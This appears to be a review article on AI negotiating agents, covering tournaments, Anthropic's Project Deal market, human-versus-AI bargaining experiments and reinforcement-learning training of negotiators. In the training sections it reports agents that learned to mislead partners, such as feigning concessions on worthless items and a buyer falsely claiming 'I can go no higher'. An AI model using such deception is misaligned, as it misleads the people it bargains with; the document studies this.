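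A rigid strategy called Tough exposed consistent weaknesses in the Gemini and Claude models, so an agent's success against ordinary opponents may be a poor guide to how it will do against one that refuses to concede. More detailed strategic advice in the prompt reduced obvious mistakes. These results do not separate style from capability, but they suggest that more reasoning is not the only way to bargain well, since o3-mini is a reasoning model and GPT-4o is not.

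### Language models against other programs

People were building negotiating programs long before language models could negotiate. The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) has run every year since 2010. Its programs usually bargain over a fixed list of issues, and each side knows only its own priorities.

In ANAC's *Tournament 19190 Results*, 40 programs took part in 25,600 negotiations, and each program's score is its average result in the 1,280 it played. The winner scored 5,154 and the runner-up 5,092, a gap small enough to be due to chance. The ranking gives no direct credit for the other side's result, so a program that finds a good trade benefits only if the trade raises its own result or makes the other side more likely to accept. But the average score of all 40 programs would measure joint gains, because it includes both sides of every negotiation.

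A program can also do well by exploiting how a competition is set up. According to de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues (2026), in *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*, a simple strategy called MiCRO beat the strongest programs from four ANAC competitions by taking advantage of regularities in the scenarios, without learning or trying to work out what its opponent wanted.

Their own tournament simulates a freight market in which nine shippers each need a carrier for their goods. Every shipper negotiates a price with every carrier at the same time, and each pair has at most 12 turns. A matching procedure then gives each shipper at most one carrier. Shippers prefer the cheapest carrier that agreed on a price with them, and carriers prefer the shipper that pays the most. An agent can therefore agree on a price and still lose the deal to a rival.

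Nine programs played on both sides of the market. The simplest, R, lowers its price on a fixed schedule. OPT2 predicts the other side's next offer from its earlier offers and chooses the price with the best expected result. ML2 learned to imitate OPT2. RL learned by reinforcement learning in isolated negotiations, and RL2 did so while competing with rivals. The researchers also ran versions of the market with only seven carriers or only seven shippers, leaving out a different pair of programs each time.

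The table shows how often some of the carriers got a load and their average margin over the route's reference price. A carrier without a load has a margin of zero.

| Carrier | Balanced market | Carriers scarce | Shippers scarce |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML2 | 79%, $99 | 84%, $112 | 62%, $65 |
| RL | 62%, $90 | 84%, $142 | 16%, $41 |
| OPT2 | 80%, $84 | 91%, $114 | 69%, $64 |
| RL2 | 92%, $29 | 93%, $36 | 92%, $36 |
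| R | 93%, −$46 | 93%, −$19 | 94%, −$62 |

R got the most loads but earned the least because it gave way on price. RL held out for a high price, and when carriers were scarce it earned more than any of its eight rivals. When shippers were scarce, it got a load only 16% of the time, though it earned about $250 on each one. Demanding a high price works well for a carrier that shippers can't easily replace, but poorly when cheaper carriers are available.

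A missed match in this market differs from an impasse because, if a shipper rejects RL for a cheaper carrier, the goods still travel and the joint surplus goes to a different pair. RL's low match rate therefore cost RL money but did not necessarily reduce the market's total gain.

RL2 did not collapse as a carrier, as RL had, but it did badly as a shipper. In two of the three market conditions it earned less than all eight other shippers. The researchers traced this to a mismatch between its training against rivals, where it handled one negotiation at a time, and the tournament, where it handled several at once.

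The language models did worse than the best of these programs. De Avila-Armenta's team entered nine models ranging in size from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training. The language model did significantly worse in 32 of 36 comparisons with OPT2 and ML2, and significantly better in none.

Model size did not reliably predict results either. Meta's Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, earned the highest average profit of the 12 agents on the shippers' side, though its lead could be chance. A version of DeepSeek-R1 of the same size got a match only 2.5% of the time because its answers often exceeded the 90-second limit. De Avila-Armenta and colleagues ran the models on a single workstation whose graphics card was too small for the largest ones, so the failure was due more to the hardware than to any lack of bargaining skill.

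These results are consistent with TERMS-Bench, where the best language models collected far more than simple programs did. OPT2 and ML2 are much more sophisticated than a program that concedes a fixed fraction each time, and the freight tournament used only models small enough to run on one computer, none of them a current flagship. For a company that negotiates only over price, a specialized program may still be a better choice than a small language model.

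## AI agents trading real goods and bargaining with people

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers told each agent what a deal was worth to it. An agent that trades for a real owner has to work this out from what the owner has said. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market with such agents, held at the company's San Francisco office in December 2025. The agents bought and sold employees' belongings, and the employees then exchanged the actual goods.

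### A market among colleagues

Sixty-nine employees volunteered, and each received a $100 budget. The company paid this out afterwards as a gift card, adding the value of what the person had sold and subtracting the value of what they had bought. Anthropic's language model Claude interviewed each volunteer for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The answers went into the agents' instructions. The agents then posted items on Slack, a workplace messaging service, and haggled in ordinary language. The volunteers could not intervene once trading began.

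Four copies of the market ran at the same time, and each person had the same belongings and instructions in all four. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the other two, each person was equally likely to get Opus 4.5 or Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model. This let Anthropic compare how the same person did with a stronger and a weaker agent. The goods changed hands according to one of the all-Opus markets, but participants learned which market counted only after filling in a survey.

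In that market the agents closed 186 deals, worth just over $4,000, from more than 500 listed items. One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had. In an experiment with assigned values, buying at a good price would count as a success, but a second snowboard is probably worth little to him. An agent can therefore fail to create value by misjudging its own side's preferences, even if it reads the other side's correctly.

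### Who paid for the better prices

Anthropic first compared 44 items that sold in both mixed markets, with an Opus seller in one and a Haiku seller in the other. The Opus sellers got $3.64 more per item on average. For example, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, and Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

A second estimate used all 782 deals from the four markets and adjusted for the item and both agents' models. An Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each difference is about an eighth of the $20.05 average price, and neither is likely to be due to chance.

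These price differences are transfers between buyer and seller. If both sides of a deal switch from Haiku to Opus, the two effects nearly cancel and the price rises by 23 cents. The 364 deals in the two mixed markets were distributed as follows.

| Seller | Buyer | Deals | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | Opus | 115 | $18.63 |
| Opus | Haiku | 93 | $24.18 |
| Haiku | Opus | 104 | $18.84 |
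| Haiku | Haiku | 52 | $19.69 |

Opus sellers got about $5.50 more from Haiku buyers than from Opus buyers, while Haiku sellers got roughly the same from both. That suggests a strong seller profits mainly when the buyer is weak. But the four pairings traded different items, so part of the gap may come from differences in the items. Agents also chose whom to deal with, and Anthropic points out that if Opus was better at finding good opportunities, the estimates may overstate how well it bargained.

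Some of the higher prices may also have come with a larger joint surplus. Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, and several interested buyers bid the price up to $65. Haiku asked $40 for the same ruby and settled at $35. When buyers compete, the item is more likely to go to whoever values it most, which raises the joint surplus. If the same person would have bought the ruby either way, the extra $30 was only a transfer from buyer to seller.

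### New trades or other people's trades

People with an Opus agent closed 2.07 more deals on average than people with a Haiku agent, and this difference is very unlikely to be chance. Items that Opus agents listed were also about 7 percentage points more likely to sell, but this effect could be chance. Participants listed about eight items each, so the higher sale rate adds roughly half a sale per person, and more than half of the extra deals were probably purchases.

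An extra purchase by one agent doesn't necessarily increase the number of deals in the market. If an Opus buyer gets to a lamp before a Haiku buyer who would have bought it, the deal goes to the Opus user instead of the Haiku user. Telling new deals from ones taken from other buyers requires comparing whole markets.

The two all-Opus markets produced 418 deals, compared with 364 in the two mixed markets. People in the all-Opus markets took part in 6.1 deals on average. In the mixed markets, assuming an even split between the models, people with Opus took part in about 6.2 and people with Haiku in about 4.4. If Opus agents had mainly taken deals from Haiku agents, they should have closed more deals per person in the mixed markets than in the all-Opus markets. They closed about the same number, which suggests that most of the deals Haiku users missed did not happen.

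The comparison is fragile, though, because the two all-Opus markets closed 186 and 232 deals with the same people, goods and model. That difference of 46 is larger than the average difference of 27 between an all-Opus market and a mixed one. More capable agents probably did create some extra trade, but estimating how much would take many more repetitions of the market.

It is also unclear whether Opus users gained more from the additional deals or from the better prices. Across all four markets, each person averaged about 5.7 deals, roughly half as a seller and half as a buyer, so the price advantage was worth about $14.50 per person. The additional deals were worth more than that only if each brought its user more than $7. In interviews, sellers gave the lowest prices they would accept, but buyers described what they wanted before they knew what would be for sale. Most buyers therefore have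 no recorded reservation price, so the joint surplus can't be measured.

### What the owners asked for and what they noticed

Some volunteers told their agents to bargain hard, including one who asked for lowball opening offers, while others wanted their colleagues to think of them as nice. Anthropic had Claude classify the interviews by whether the instructions were aggressive. Aggressive buyers did not pay less, and aggressive sellers were not clearly more likely to sell. Aggressive sellers did get about $6 more per item, but the asking prices they gave in their interviews were also about $26 higher, which explains almost all of the difference.

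This resembles the evidence on people, whose targets affected the price more clearly than their ability did. A number in the instructions seems to matter more than a request to be tough. But owners of more valuable things also ask higher prices, so the asking price may not have caused the better result.

Anthropic concludes that the choice of model mattered much more than the instructions. Its evidence about models is stronger, because people got their models at random and many had both. Each person chose their own instructions and kept them in all four markets, so people who chose aggressive instructions differed in other ways from those who chose friendly ones, and the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of instructions. The company acknowledges that its result is in some tension with work by Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that people's prompts and demographic characteristics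 affect how well their agents do.

Participants did not clearly notice when they had the weaker agent. After the trading, they saw the results of all four markets and ranked them. Among those who answered, 28 had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. Seventeen preferred the Opus result and 11 preferred the Haiku result, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On a fairness scale from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents averaged 4.06.

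The survey is too small to show that people cannot tell the difference. With 28 people, at least 20 would have had to prefer the same model for the result to be statistically significant by the usual test. An average close to the middle of the fairness scale can also come from deals that were unfair in opposite directions. But these participants had more information than most owners will, because they could compare four results for the same belongings. Someone who sells a bike once for $38 cannot know that another agent would have got $65.

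The market was also unusually friendly. The volunteers were colleagues at an AI company who would meet to hand over the goods, and Anthropic did not try to make the market competitive. Anthropic's staff designed and analyzed the experiment, and the company sells both models, so it has a commercial interest in the finding that the more expensive one gets better deals. An independent team could repeat the experiment with strangers and with models from several developers.

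### The same game for people and AI agents

Project Deal had no human traders for comparison. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had people and AI agents play the same trading game. Three players each start with ten chips of every color, and a game has two, three or four colors. A green chip is worth $0.50 to everyone. For every other color, each player has a private value between $0.10 and $1.00. The players take turns proposing to swap chips of one color for chips of another, with nine proposals per game. If both other players accept, one is chosen at random to make the trade.

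Suppose one player values blue chips at $0.20 and another values them at $0.90. Each blue chip the first player sells to the second adds $0.70 to the joint surplus, however many green chips the buyer pays for it. Green chips play the same role as the payment in Liang and Xu's contracts.

The researchers recruited 216 people, who earned a fixed fee plus any gain in the value of their chips. They then replayed the same starting positions with two language models from 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and with a Bayesian program written for this game. The program keeps a list of possible values for the other players' chips, removes those that an acceptance or refusal rules out, and proposes the trade with the highest expected gain for itself. The table gives the ranges across the three versions of the game.

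| Players | Joint surplus captured | Typical proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian program | 74–80% | Asks for more chips than it offers, and others often refuse |
| People and GPT-4o | 54–69% | People offer about one chip for one, while GPT-4o offers more than it asks for |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42–45% | Also tends to offer more than it asks for |

In the version with three colors, groups of GPT-4o agents captured 62% of the possible surplus and groups of people captured 59%, a negligible difference. GPT-4o agents made generous proposals, some of which cost the proposer money, and other GPT-4o agents usually accepted them. People proposed trades that looked fair, and other people refused them more often.

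The Bayesian program made the greediest proposals and also produced the largest joint surplus. Every group consisted of a single kind of player, so the program could not gain at the expense of a different kind, although Qian and colleagues describe it as extracting the most surplus. The program was better at finding valuable trades. A refusal used up only one of nine turns and gave it information about the other players' values. GPT-4o agents often traded chips away early on poor terms and then lacked the chips for a better trade later, so their high acceptance rate overstated their skill at creating joint gains.

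GPT-4o tended to give more than it asked for, which suggests that it would have lost to the Bayesian program, and perhaps to people, but the experiment did not test this. The experiment also provides little evidence about newer models, because the two that Qian and colleagues tried, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, could not reliably propose valid trades. Asking the 2024 models to draft several proposals and choose among them did not help much.

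### A greater readiness to agree

A second comparison found that AI agents created more value than people did. Kirshner, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *AI exhibits human-like bargaining behaviour*, had language models play suppliers and retailers negotiating a wholesale price and an order quantity under uncertain demand. They compared the results with those of people in an earlier experiment by Davis and Hyndman (2021). The models' supply chains were more efficient, meaning that the two sides together earned more of the possible profit.

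Kirshner and colleagues attribute this to the models being more willing to make a deal, on the short-sighted view "that any agreement is better than no agreement". They suggest the models learned to be accommodating from training on human feedback, which rewards cooperative answers. The same willingness reduced some agents' share. When production costs rose, suppliers' margins shrank more in the AI negotiations than in the human ones, because the models accepted less profitable terms. Hiding the supplier's costs also made the models' deals less efficient.

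Within one negotiation, any profitable deal beats no deal, so a model can reasonably accept a thin margin at the last moment, but it makes a mistake if it accepts one while there is still time to ask for more. If training makes models agreeable in general, they may close more deals but take a smaller share of each.

In the house sale that Shah and colleagues simulated, people opened close to the middle of the zone of possible agreement, while every AI buyer opened at $225,000, the lowest price the seller could accept. People's most common strategy, used in 30% of their negotiations, was to listen actively and ask empathetic questions. The four small models did this less than 5% of the time. Such questions should matter most in a contract with several terms, where the answers can show what to trade.

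### People against AI agents

None of these comparisons includes a person bargaining with an AI agent. *GLEE* (Shapira, Madmon and colleagues, 2024) includes games that 3,405 people played with language models, along with more than 80,000 games among 13 models released in 2024 and early 2025. In one game, a seller and a buyer bargain over the price of a product. In another, two players divide a sum that usually shrinks with each round of delay, as in Rubinstein's model.

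When bargaining over the price of a product, people gained less than every model, both as sellers and as buyers. The researchers measured each player's gain relative to that of Gemini 1.5 Flash. Human sellers scored 26.6 points below it and human buyers 14.5 points below, while the other 12 models scored 2 to 5 points above it. The models therefore differed much less from one another than from people. These scores reflect only each player's own gain, so they do not show whether people missed deals or agreed to bad prices.

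When dividing a sum, people gained more than any model when they made the first offer and less than any model when they responded to one. Shapira and colleagues think the cause is anchoring. The correlation between the first offer and the opener's final payoff was 0.63 when a model opened against a person but only 0.18 when a person opened against a model, so the models seem to have been less influenced by the first offer than people were.

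The first offer may predict the final payoff because of anchoring, but it also predicts the payoff when the responder accepts it. Where delay shrinks the sum, accepting early preserves value for both sides. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would have to look only at games in which the responder refused the opening offer.

People may also bargain differently depending on whether they know the other side is a machine. In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026), laboratory participants divided 100 points with another person or with an agent based on a GPT model. The first player makes an offer, the second can make a counteroffer, and the first can then make a final offer. Each refusal cuts the value of a point to 60% of what it was for the first player and to 40% for the second.

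If both players cared only about points, the first would keep 84 and offer 16. The second player could refuse and keep at most 40 points in the next stage, but those would be worth only 16 by then. If the second player refuses and the two then split the points evenly, their shares are worth 30 and 20, half of the original total. Players can achieve joint gains in this game only by agreeing early, and the size of the offer determines their shares.

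Participants offered less to the AI agent than to other people, but took no longer to reach agreement with it. In a third condition, the AI agent's earnings could go to another participant. People then accepted unfair offers from the agent more often and reached agreement earlier, although they did not make significantly more generous offers. Reminding people that an agent acts for someone thus preserved more of the total, but also made them easier to exploit.

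This is a simple game with a known sum, and the agent had nothing to discover. Fu and colleagues also review experiments on richer negotiations. In one by Chen and Huang (2026), human retailers bargained with AI suppliers over a wholesale price and a quantity, and the results mostly resembled those of bargaining between people. But when the retailers bore the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could exchange only structured offers, the AI suppliers got higher prices and a larger share of the surplus. In contrast, banning messages helped the buyer among Liang and Xu's GPT-5-mini agents.

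These experiments compare people with AI agents in general. None had the same people bargain with both a weaker and a stronger model from one family, which would show how a model's capability changes the result for the person. People did poorly against 2024 models when bargaining over a single price, which gives little reason to expect them to do as well as 2026 models.

### Agents already in commercial use

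Companies have used negotiating agents with both suppliers and customers. Fu and colleagues mention three: Walmart's chatbots, which negotiate prices and terms with suppliers; Nibble, a bot that customers of the online clothing retailer ASOS can haggle with; and a language-model agent for buyers and sellers on Xianyu, a Chinese marketplace for second-hand goods.

Such a company can most easily measure its own savings, but these are a poor measure of joint gains. Suppose a retailer buys $100,000 worth of goods and pays after 30 days. The supplier borrows money at 12% a year and the retailer at 4%, so a month's delay costs the supplier $1,000 and is worth $333 to the retailer. The retailer's agent could negotiate any of the following changes.

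| Change | Retailer gains | Supplier gains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price falls by 1% | $1,000 | −$1,000 | $0 |
| Retailer pays 30 days later | $333 | −$1,000 | −$667 |
| Retailer pays at once for a 0.6% discount | $267 | $400 | $667 |

The retailer gains from each deal. The lower price earns it the most but adds nothing to the two sides' combined gain, and later payment earns it a little but costs the supplier three times that amount. Paying immediately in exchange for a discount is logrolling, and it looks like the least successful deal in the retailer's accounts. A company that rewarded its agent only for savings would steer it away from the one change that benefits both sides.

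To find out whether a better agent creates value, a company would need its suppliers' results as well as its own. It could estimate their results by asking them, before talks begin, what early payment or a larger order is worth to them. It could also give suppliers agents based on either a stronger or a weaker model, assigned at random as Anthropic did, and then see which group kept its margins and renewed its contracts.

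Agents may also create value by negotiating contracts that are too small to be worth a person's time, as some of Walmart's may be. If the alternative is standard terms that nobody discusses, even a mediocre agent could find a trade, such as earlier payment in return for a discount. That gain would come from negotiating at all, so a company could not credit it to a more capable model unless it also tried a weaker one on the same contracts.

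## What training a model to bargain changes

Comparing finished models shows which skills go together, but not what produced them. GPT-5.2 differs from GPT-5-mini in size, training and much else, any of which could explain why it claims a larger share. In a training study, researchers reward one model for a particular result over many negotiations, then compare it with the original version. The model's other features stay the same, so the experiment can show which skill a given reward produces.

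The result also depends on the training partner, because a model learns whatever works against the opponents it trains against. Companies that train their own agents must choose both the reward and the partner, and they will probably reward an agent for the company's own gains.

### Hats, books and balls

The Deal or No Deal game comes from an early experiment at Facebook. For *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues collected 5,808 dialogues in which pairs of people, recruited online, divided books, hats and balls. The whole set was worth 10 points to each person, and neither could see the other's values. If they failed to agree, both got nothing.

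The researchers first trained a small neural network to imitate these dialogues. It wrote fluent English but compromised too readily. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the agent negotiated 4,086 times with a fixed copy of the imitation model. Training made the messages that led to a higher score more likely. The copy had to stay fixed because when both sides learned, their language drifted away from English. Some agents also planned ahead by drafting ten candidates for each message, simulating five continuations of each and sending the candidate with the best average result.

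The scores below count a failed negotiation as zero.

| Agent | Partner | Deals closed | Agent's score | Partner's score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | Imitation model | 87.9% | 5.4 | 5.5 | 10.9 |
| Trained on own score | Imitation model | 89.9% | 7.1 | 4.2 | 11.3 |
| Trained, with planning | Imitation model | 94.4% | 8.3 | 4.2 | 12.5 |
| Imitation only | People | 76.5% | 4.7 | 5.8 | 10.5 |
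| Trained on own score | People | 67.3% | 4.3 | 5.0 | 9.3 |
| Trained, with planning | People | 57.2% | 4.6 | 4.2 | 8.8 |

Against the partner it had trained with, the agent gained 1.7 points and the partner lost 1.3. When the agent negotiated with people, both sides scored lower than when the imitation model did. With planning, the trained agent outscored its human partners, which Lewis and colleagues count as a success. But compared with the imitation model, it scored no higher against people, and the people scored much lower.

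In completed deals with people, the two sides' total rose from 13.8 points with the imitation model to 15.1 with the trained agent that planned, and the agent's share rose from 45% to 53%. But the chance of a deal fell by a quarter, which cancelled both gains. Part of the rise in the total may also not reflect better bargaining, because the negotiations that still ended in a deal may have been the ones with an easy trade.

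The trained agents often rephrased the same demand at every turn. This worked on the imitation model, which tended to yield, but many people preferred zero points to giving in. The agents had not learned in training that a partner might walk away out of annoyance.

The agents also misled their partners. In one dialogue, an agent that valued only the two hats first asked for everything except the ball. When the other player refused, it "gave up" the four books, which were worthless to it, and got both hats, making its maximum demand look like a compromise. It scored 10 and its partner 6, the largest total available, so the pretense did not reduce their joint gains. Nobody had programmed the tactic. Lewis and colleagues report numerous such cases but no count. The agent in this dialogue both planned ahead and had trained on its own score, so it is unclear which produced the behavior.

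### Holding out and closing deals

Bergemann and colleagues trained two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3, with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters, in their tournament environment. They first used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce examples, in this case negotiations that DeepSeek-R1 had held with itself. They then used reinforcement learning against GPT-4.1. The model made eight attempts at each negotiation, and training made the behavior in attempts that scored above the group's average more likely. The researchers tested the models before and after each stage against GPT-4.1 and against o3-mini, which the models had not faced in training.

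Fine-tuning raised the models' share of the surplus by 15 to 40 percentage points in every combination of model size, role and opponent, but they usually closed fewer deals. The larger model, selling to GPT-4.1, closed 97.3% of possible deals before training and 49.3% after fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning then raised the rate to 99.0%, but the model's share of the surplus fell to 40.2%, close to the 39.4% it took before training.

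The seller's larger share did not make up for the lost deals. Before training, this seller collected about 38% of the possible surplus. Fine-tuned sellers won at most 68% of the surplus in any price range, but they closed only half of the deals, so they collected at most about 34% overall. Buyer and seller together lost half of the possible surplus.

The 8-billion-parameter model was an exception when it played the buyer. Fine-tuning raised both its deal rate against GPT-4.1 (from 53.5% to 69.8%) and its share (from 22.4% to 40.8%). Bergemann and colleagues suggest that the untrained model was too weak to negotiate coherently, so the examples taught it the basics.

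They attribute the reversal in the second stage to the reward. A model could earn up to 2.5 points per negotiation: 1 for messages in the correct format, 0.5 for not accepting or proposing terms worse than ones already rejected, and up to 1 for its share of the surplus. It got zero for the surplus part if it walked away or accepted a deal at a loss. Walking away therefore never scored better than closing a deal on that part, even when no acceptable price existed.

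This explains the bad sales well. When no deal was possible, the untrained 8-billion-parameter seller sold below its limit 4% of the time. Fine-tuning cut that to 0.5% or less. After reinforcement learning, the rate was 4% against GPT-4.1 and 6.5% against o3-mini.

It explains the lost share less well. A reward equal to the agent's share, with zero for failure, is the agent's expected payoff, so it should favor holding out for better terms whenever that raises the average. For the 14-billion seller, becoming less selective did raise the average. But the 8-billion buyer got worse at what the reward was meant to encourage. It collected about 28% of the surplus from GPT-4.1 after fine-tuning and 20.4% after reinforcement learning, and even closing every deal could not have raised it above that second figure. The other parts of the reward may have contributed, since 1.5 of the 2.5 points did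 not depend on the price and an agent that accepts an early offer has fewer chances to break the consistency rule.

Bergemann and colleagues propose an explicit penalty for deals beyond the agent's limit, training against several opponents, and a staged reward that teaches an agent to respect its limit before it learns to maximize its share. They did not test these changes.

### A reward with a penalty

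Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had used such a penalty in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They trained a buyer based on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, rewarding it with its share of the surplus if it closed a deal, zero if the talks failed, and −1 if it offered more than its budget. The seller was a copy of the same model without this training, and the software blocked any offer below the seller's cost.

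The buyer first learned to open with lower offers, which raised its share. Its offers then became so low that sellers kept refusing, and the deal rate collapsed. Next it learned to open somewhat higher and concede, and deals recovered. Finally its opening offers fell again, but it kept the seller talking longer, and about 90% of negotiations still ended in a deal.

On products it had not seen in training, the buyer's deal rate rose from 73% to 92% and its share of the surplus in completed deals from 24% to 84%. It offered more than its budget in 0.1% of negotiations, down from 10% before training. GPT-5.4, a much stronger model in general, closed as many deals as the trained buyer but won only 44% of the surplus.

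The extra deals raised the combined surplus by about 19 points of the possible surplus. The buyer gained about 60 points, so roughly two thirds of its gain came at the seller's expense.

The buyer's tactics included false claims. With a budget of $56 for one beauty product, it opened at $10, raised its offer to $30 and then told the seller "I can go no higher". The untrained model had paid the full $56.

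The trained buyer closed 75% of deals with a GPT-5.4 seller it had not trained against, while a GPT-5.4 buyer closed 91% with the same seller. The trained buyer still earned far more, but the two sides together lost 16 points of the possible surplus. Agents that bargain hard lose few deals with the partner they trained against and more with others. Lewis and colleagues' agents showed the same pattern with people.

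### Contracts with several terms

These price negotiations could not show whether rewarding a model for its own payoff also teaches it logrolling. Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) tested this in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, using contracts of seven to ten terms. On some terms, such as price, the two sides always wanted opposite things. On the others, each side had its own preferred option, and the two sides weighted the terms differently.

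The researchers trained four sellers based on Google's Gemma 4, with 2.3 to 31 billion parameters, and rewarded each one for its own result. A seller scored from 0 for its worst possible contract to 100 for its best, and −30 if the talks failed (the paper uses a scale from −0.3 to 1). The sellers negotiated with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini in training, and with Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra in testing.

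The researchers trained every seller at two learning rates, which set how much each training step changes the model. The table shows how each trained seller's scores differ from the untrained seller's in the negotiations that both closed. Figures in parentheses could easily be due to chance.

| Seller | Learning rate | Seller, opposed terms | Seller, other terms | Buyer | Both sides together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
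| 2.3 billion | Low | +1.0 | +1.5 | −1.3 | (+1.1) |
| 4.5 billion | Low | +0.6 | +1.8 | (0.0) | +2.4 |
| 12 billion | Low | +4.9 | +1.6 | −5.7 | (+0.8) |
| 31 billion | Low | +6.2 | +1.6 | −7.2 | (+0.5) |
| 2.3 billion | Three times higher | +1.5 | +1.9 | −1.1 | +2.3 |
| 4.5 billion | Three times higher | +3.7 | +5.1 | −5.5 | +3.3 |
| 12 billion | Three times higher | +6.2 | +1.5 | −4.2 | +3.5 |
| 31 billion | Three times higher | +6.5 | +1.5 | −3.9 | +4.2 |

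At the low rate, larger seller models gained more from training, and nearly all of the difference came from terms on which the buyer's and seller's interests were opposed. The two largest took 88% and 93% of their improvement from the buyer, so rewarding them for their own payoff taught them mainly to take a larger share.

With the same reward at the higher rate, the combined score rose, and the two largest sellers took only about half of their gain from the buyer. The reward alone therefore does not determine which skill a model learns. The opposed terms can also be part of a trade, such as a higher price for a better warranty, so the buyer's loss is a better sign of a transfer than the type of term.

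Tabacof and Joglekar trained each version only once, and their two smaller models have a different internal design from the larger ones, so size may not have caused the pattern. They also chose these measures after seeing the results. The table leaves out failed negotiations. The penalty for failure made even the worst contract better than none, so the sellers had no reason to learn when to walk away.

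Training also changed how the larger sellers opened negotiations. At the higher rate, the 31-billion seller named specific terms in its first message in 99.7% of negotiations, up from 26%. It typically proposed about six terms at once, and the final contract was worth 13.5 points less to it than its opening proposal. This is the anchoring that raises prices in single-issue bargaining, applied to a whole contract. Anchoring may not have produced the gains, because the 4.5-billion seller improved the most at the higher rate but opened this way in only 21% of negotiations.

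A further test shows how a model can learn its partners' weaknesses. At ten times the low rate, the smallest seller's gain came mostly from the OpenAI buyer, which is related to the models it trained against. It scored 17.5 points higher against that buyer than against Claude, compared with 3 to 8 points higher for the other versions of the same size. In completed deals, it gained 10.5 points and its buyers lost 10.5, so the training had only shifted value from the buyers to the seller.

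### Feedback in the prompt

A model can also be steered towards a goal without changing its parameters. *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2025) gave buyers a formula for judging their own deals, which they applied during the talks. The formula adds three numbers with nearly equal weights: the buyer's share of the surplus, how far the buyer has moved the seller from the opening price towards its cost, and how closely the product resembles the one the buyer wanted.

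The weights came from a survey in which people chose the better of two negotiations. The formula predicted their choices better than the buyer's profit did, partly because people cared about getting the right product.

Suppose a buyer has a budget of $500 and the seller opens at $550. The buyer guesses that the seller's cost is $400. A price of $450 would give the buyer half of the surplus and two thirds of the possible reduction. If the seller concedes more slowly than expected, the buyer raises its estimate of the cost and recalculates. Without the formula, the same models tended to reason about tactics, such as pretending to lose interest. With the formula, GPT-4o's deal rate rose by 19 points and its average score rose by 0.50, out of a maximum of 3.

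Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026) later tested newer models and fine-tuned one in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*. The average score appears to count a failed negotiation as zero, so dividing it by the deal rate gives a rough score per completed deal. MERIT feedback raised this score from about 1.64 to 1.81 for six buyers negotiating with a DeepSeek-V3.2 seller over a single product. Without it, the buyers already closed 96% of their deals, and that rate didn't change. The buyers gained by getting better prices at the seller's expense.

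Fine-tuning mainly improved a different factor, the deal rate. The researchers trained gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, on dialogues that people had preferred. When several products were for sale, its deal rate rose from 65% to 93%, while its score per deal rose only from about 1.51 to 1.57. Most of the improvement was therefore integrative, even though the scoring formula does not account for the seller.

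The part of the score for getting the right product can also reflect joint surplus, because a buyer can gain from a more suitable camera without the seller losing anything. But the formula measures similarity between product descriptions, not how much more the buyer values one camera than another. It also ignores the seller's profit, so an agent that followed it would have no reason to accept a slightly less suitable product that was much cheaper for the seller to supply, unless the seller passed on some of the savings.

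### What each reward teaches

In the contract over X and Y, the logrolling deal gives each side 80. A side that also claims 30% of the other's issue gets 86 and leaves the other 56. The table shows how four possible rewards for A would rate these deals. The last column covers the case in which B demands the extra 30%, and A can either accept or insist on 80 each and risk an impasse worth nothing to either side.

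| Reward for A | 80 each | A also takes 30% of Y | When A should resist B's demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a deal | 1 | 1 | Never |
| A's own payoff | 80 | 86 | If B gives way more than 70% of the time |
| Joint surplus | 160 | 142 | If B gives way more than 89% of the time |
| Product of the two gains | 6,400 | 4,816 | If B gives way more than 75% of the time |

An agent rewarded only for reaching deals learns to accept anything. This raises the chance of agreement, but its reward doesn't depend on the other two factors, so it might give B both issues. The total would then be 100 instead of 160, and A would get nothing.

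A reward for A's own payoff covers the deal rate, the joint surplus and A's share, and training tends to improve whichever has the most room to grow and is easiest to improve. Liu and colleagues' buyer began with a deal rate of 73%, which could rise by little more than a third, and a share of 24%, which could quadruple. Contracts with several terms leave more room to increase the joint surplus, as the AgenticPay benchmark showed. But finding a trade takes more steps than repeating a demand, which may be why the larger Gemma sellers improved mostly on the terms where the two sides' interests were opposed.

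Rewarding an agent for joint surplus removes its reason to make the extra demand, but also most of its reason to resist one. If the parties can pay each other, the agent has no reason to refuse any payment B asks for, because payments do not change the joint surplus. A selfish counterpart could take nearly everything, and the owner would probably stop using the agent.

Rewarding A for the product of the two gains, the quantity that Nash's solution maximizes, is a compromise. The product favors even deals, so A would not make the demand and would resist B's demand more readily than an agent rewarded for joint surplus. A would still give way to an opponent that almost never backs down.

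These calculations cover only one contract. All the reinforcement learning described here rewarded an agent for its own result, so it provides no evidence on whether joint gains would last against selfish opponents. Baumann's mixed results with much simpler programs do not settle the question either.

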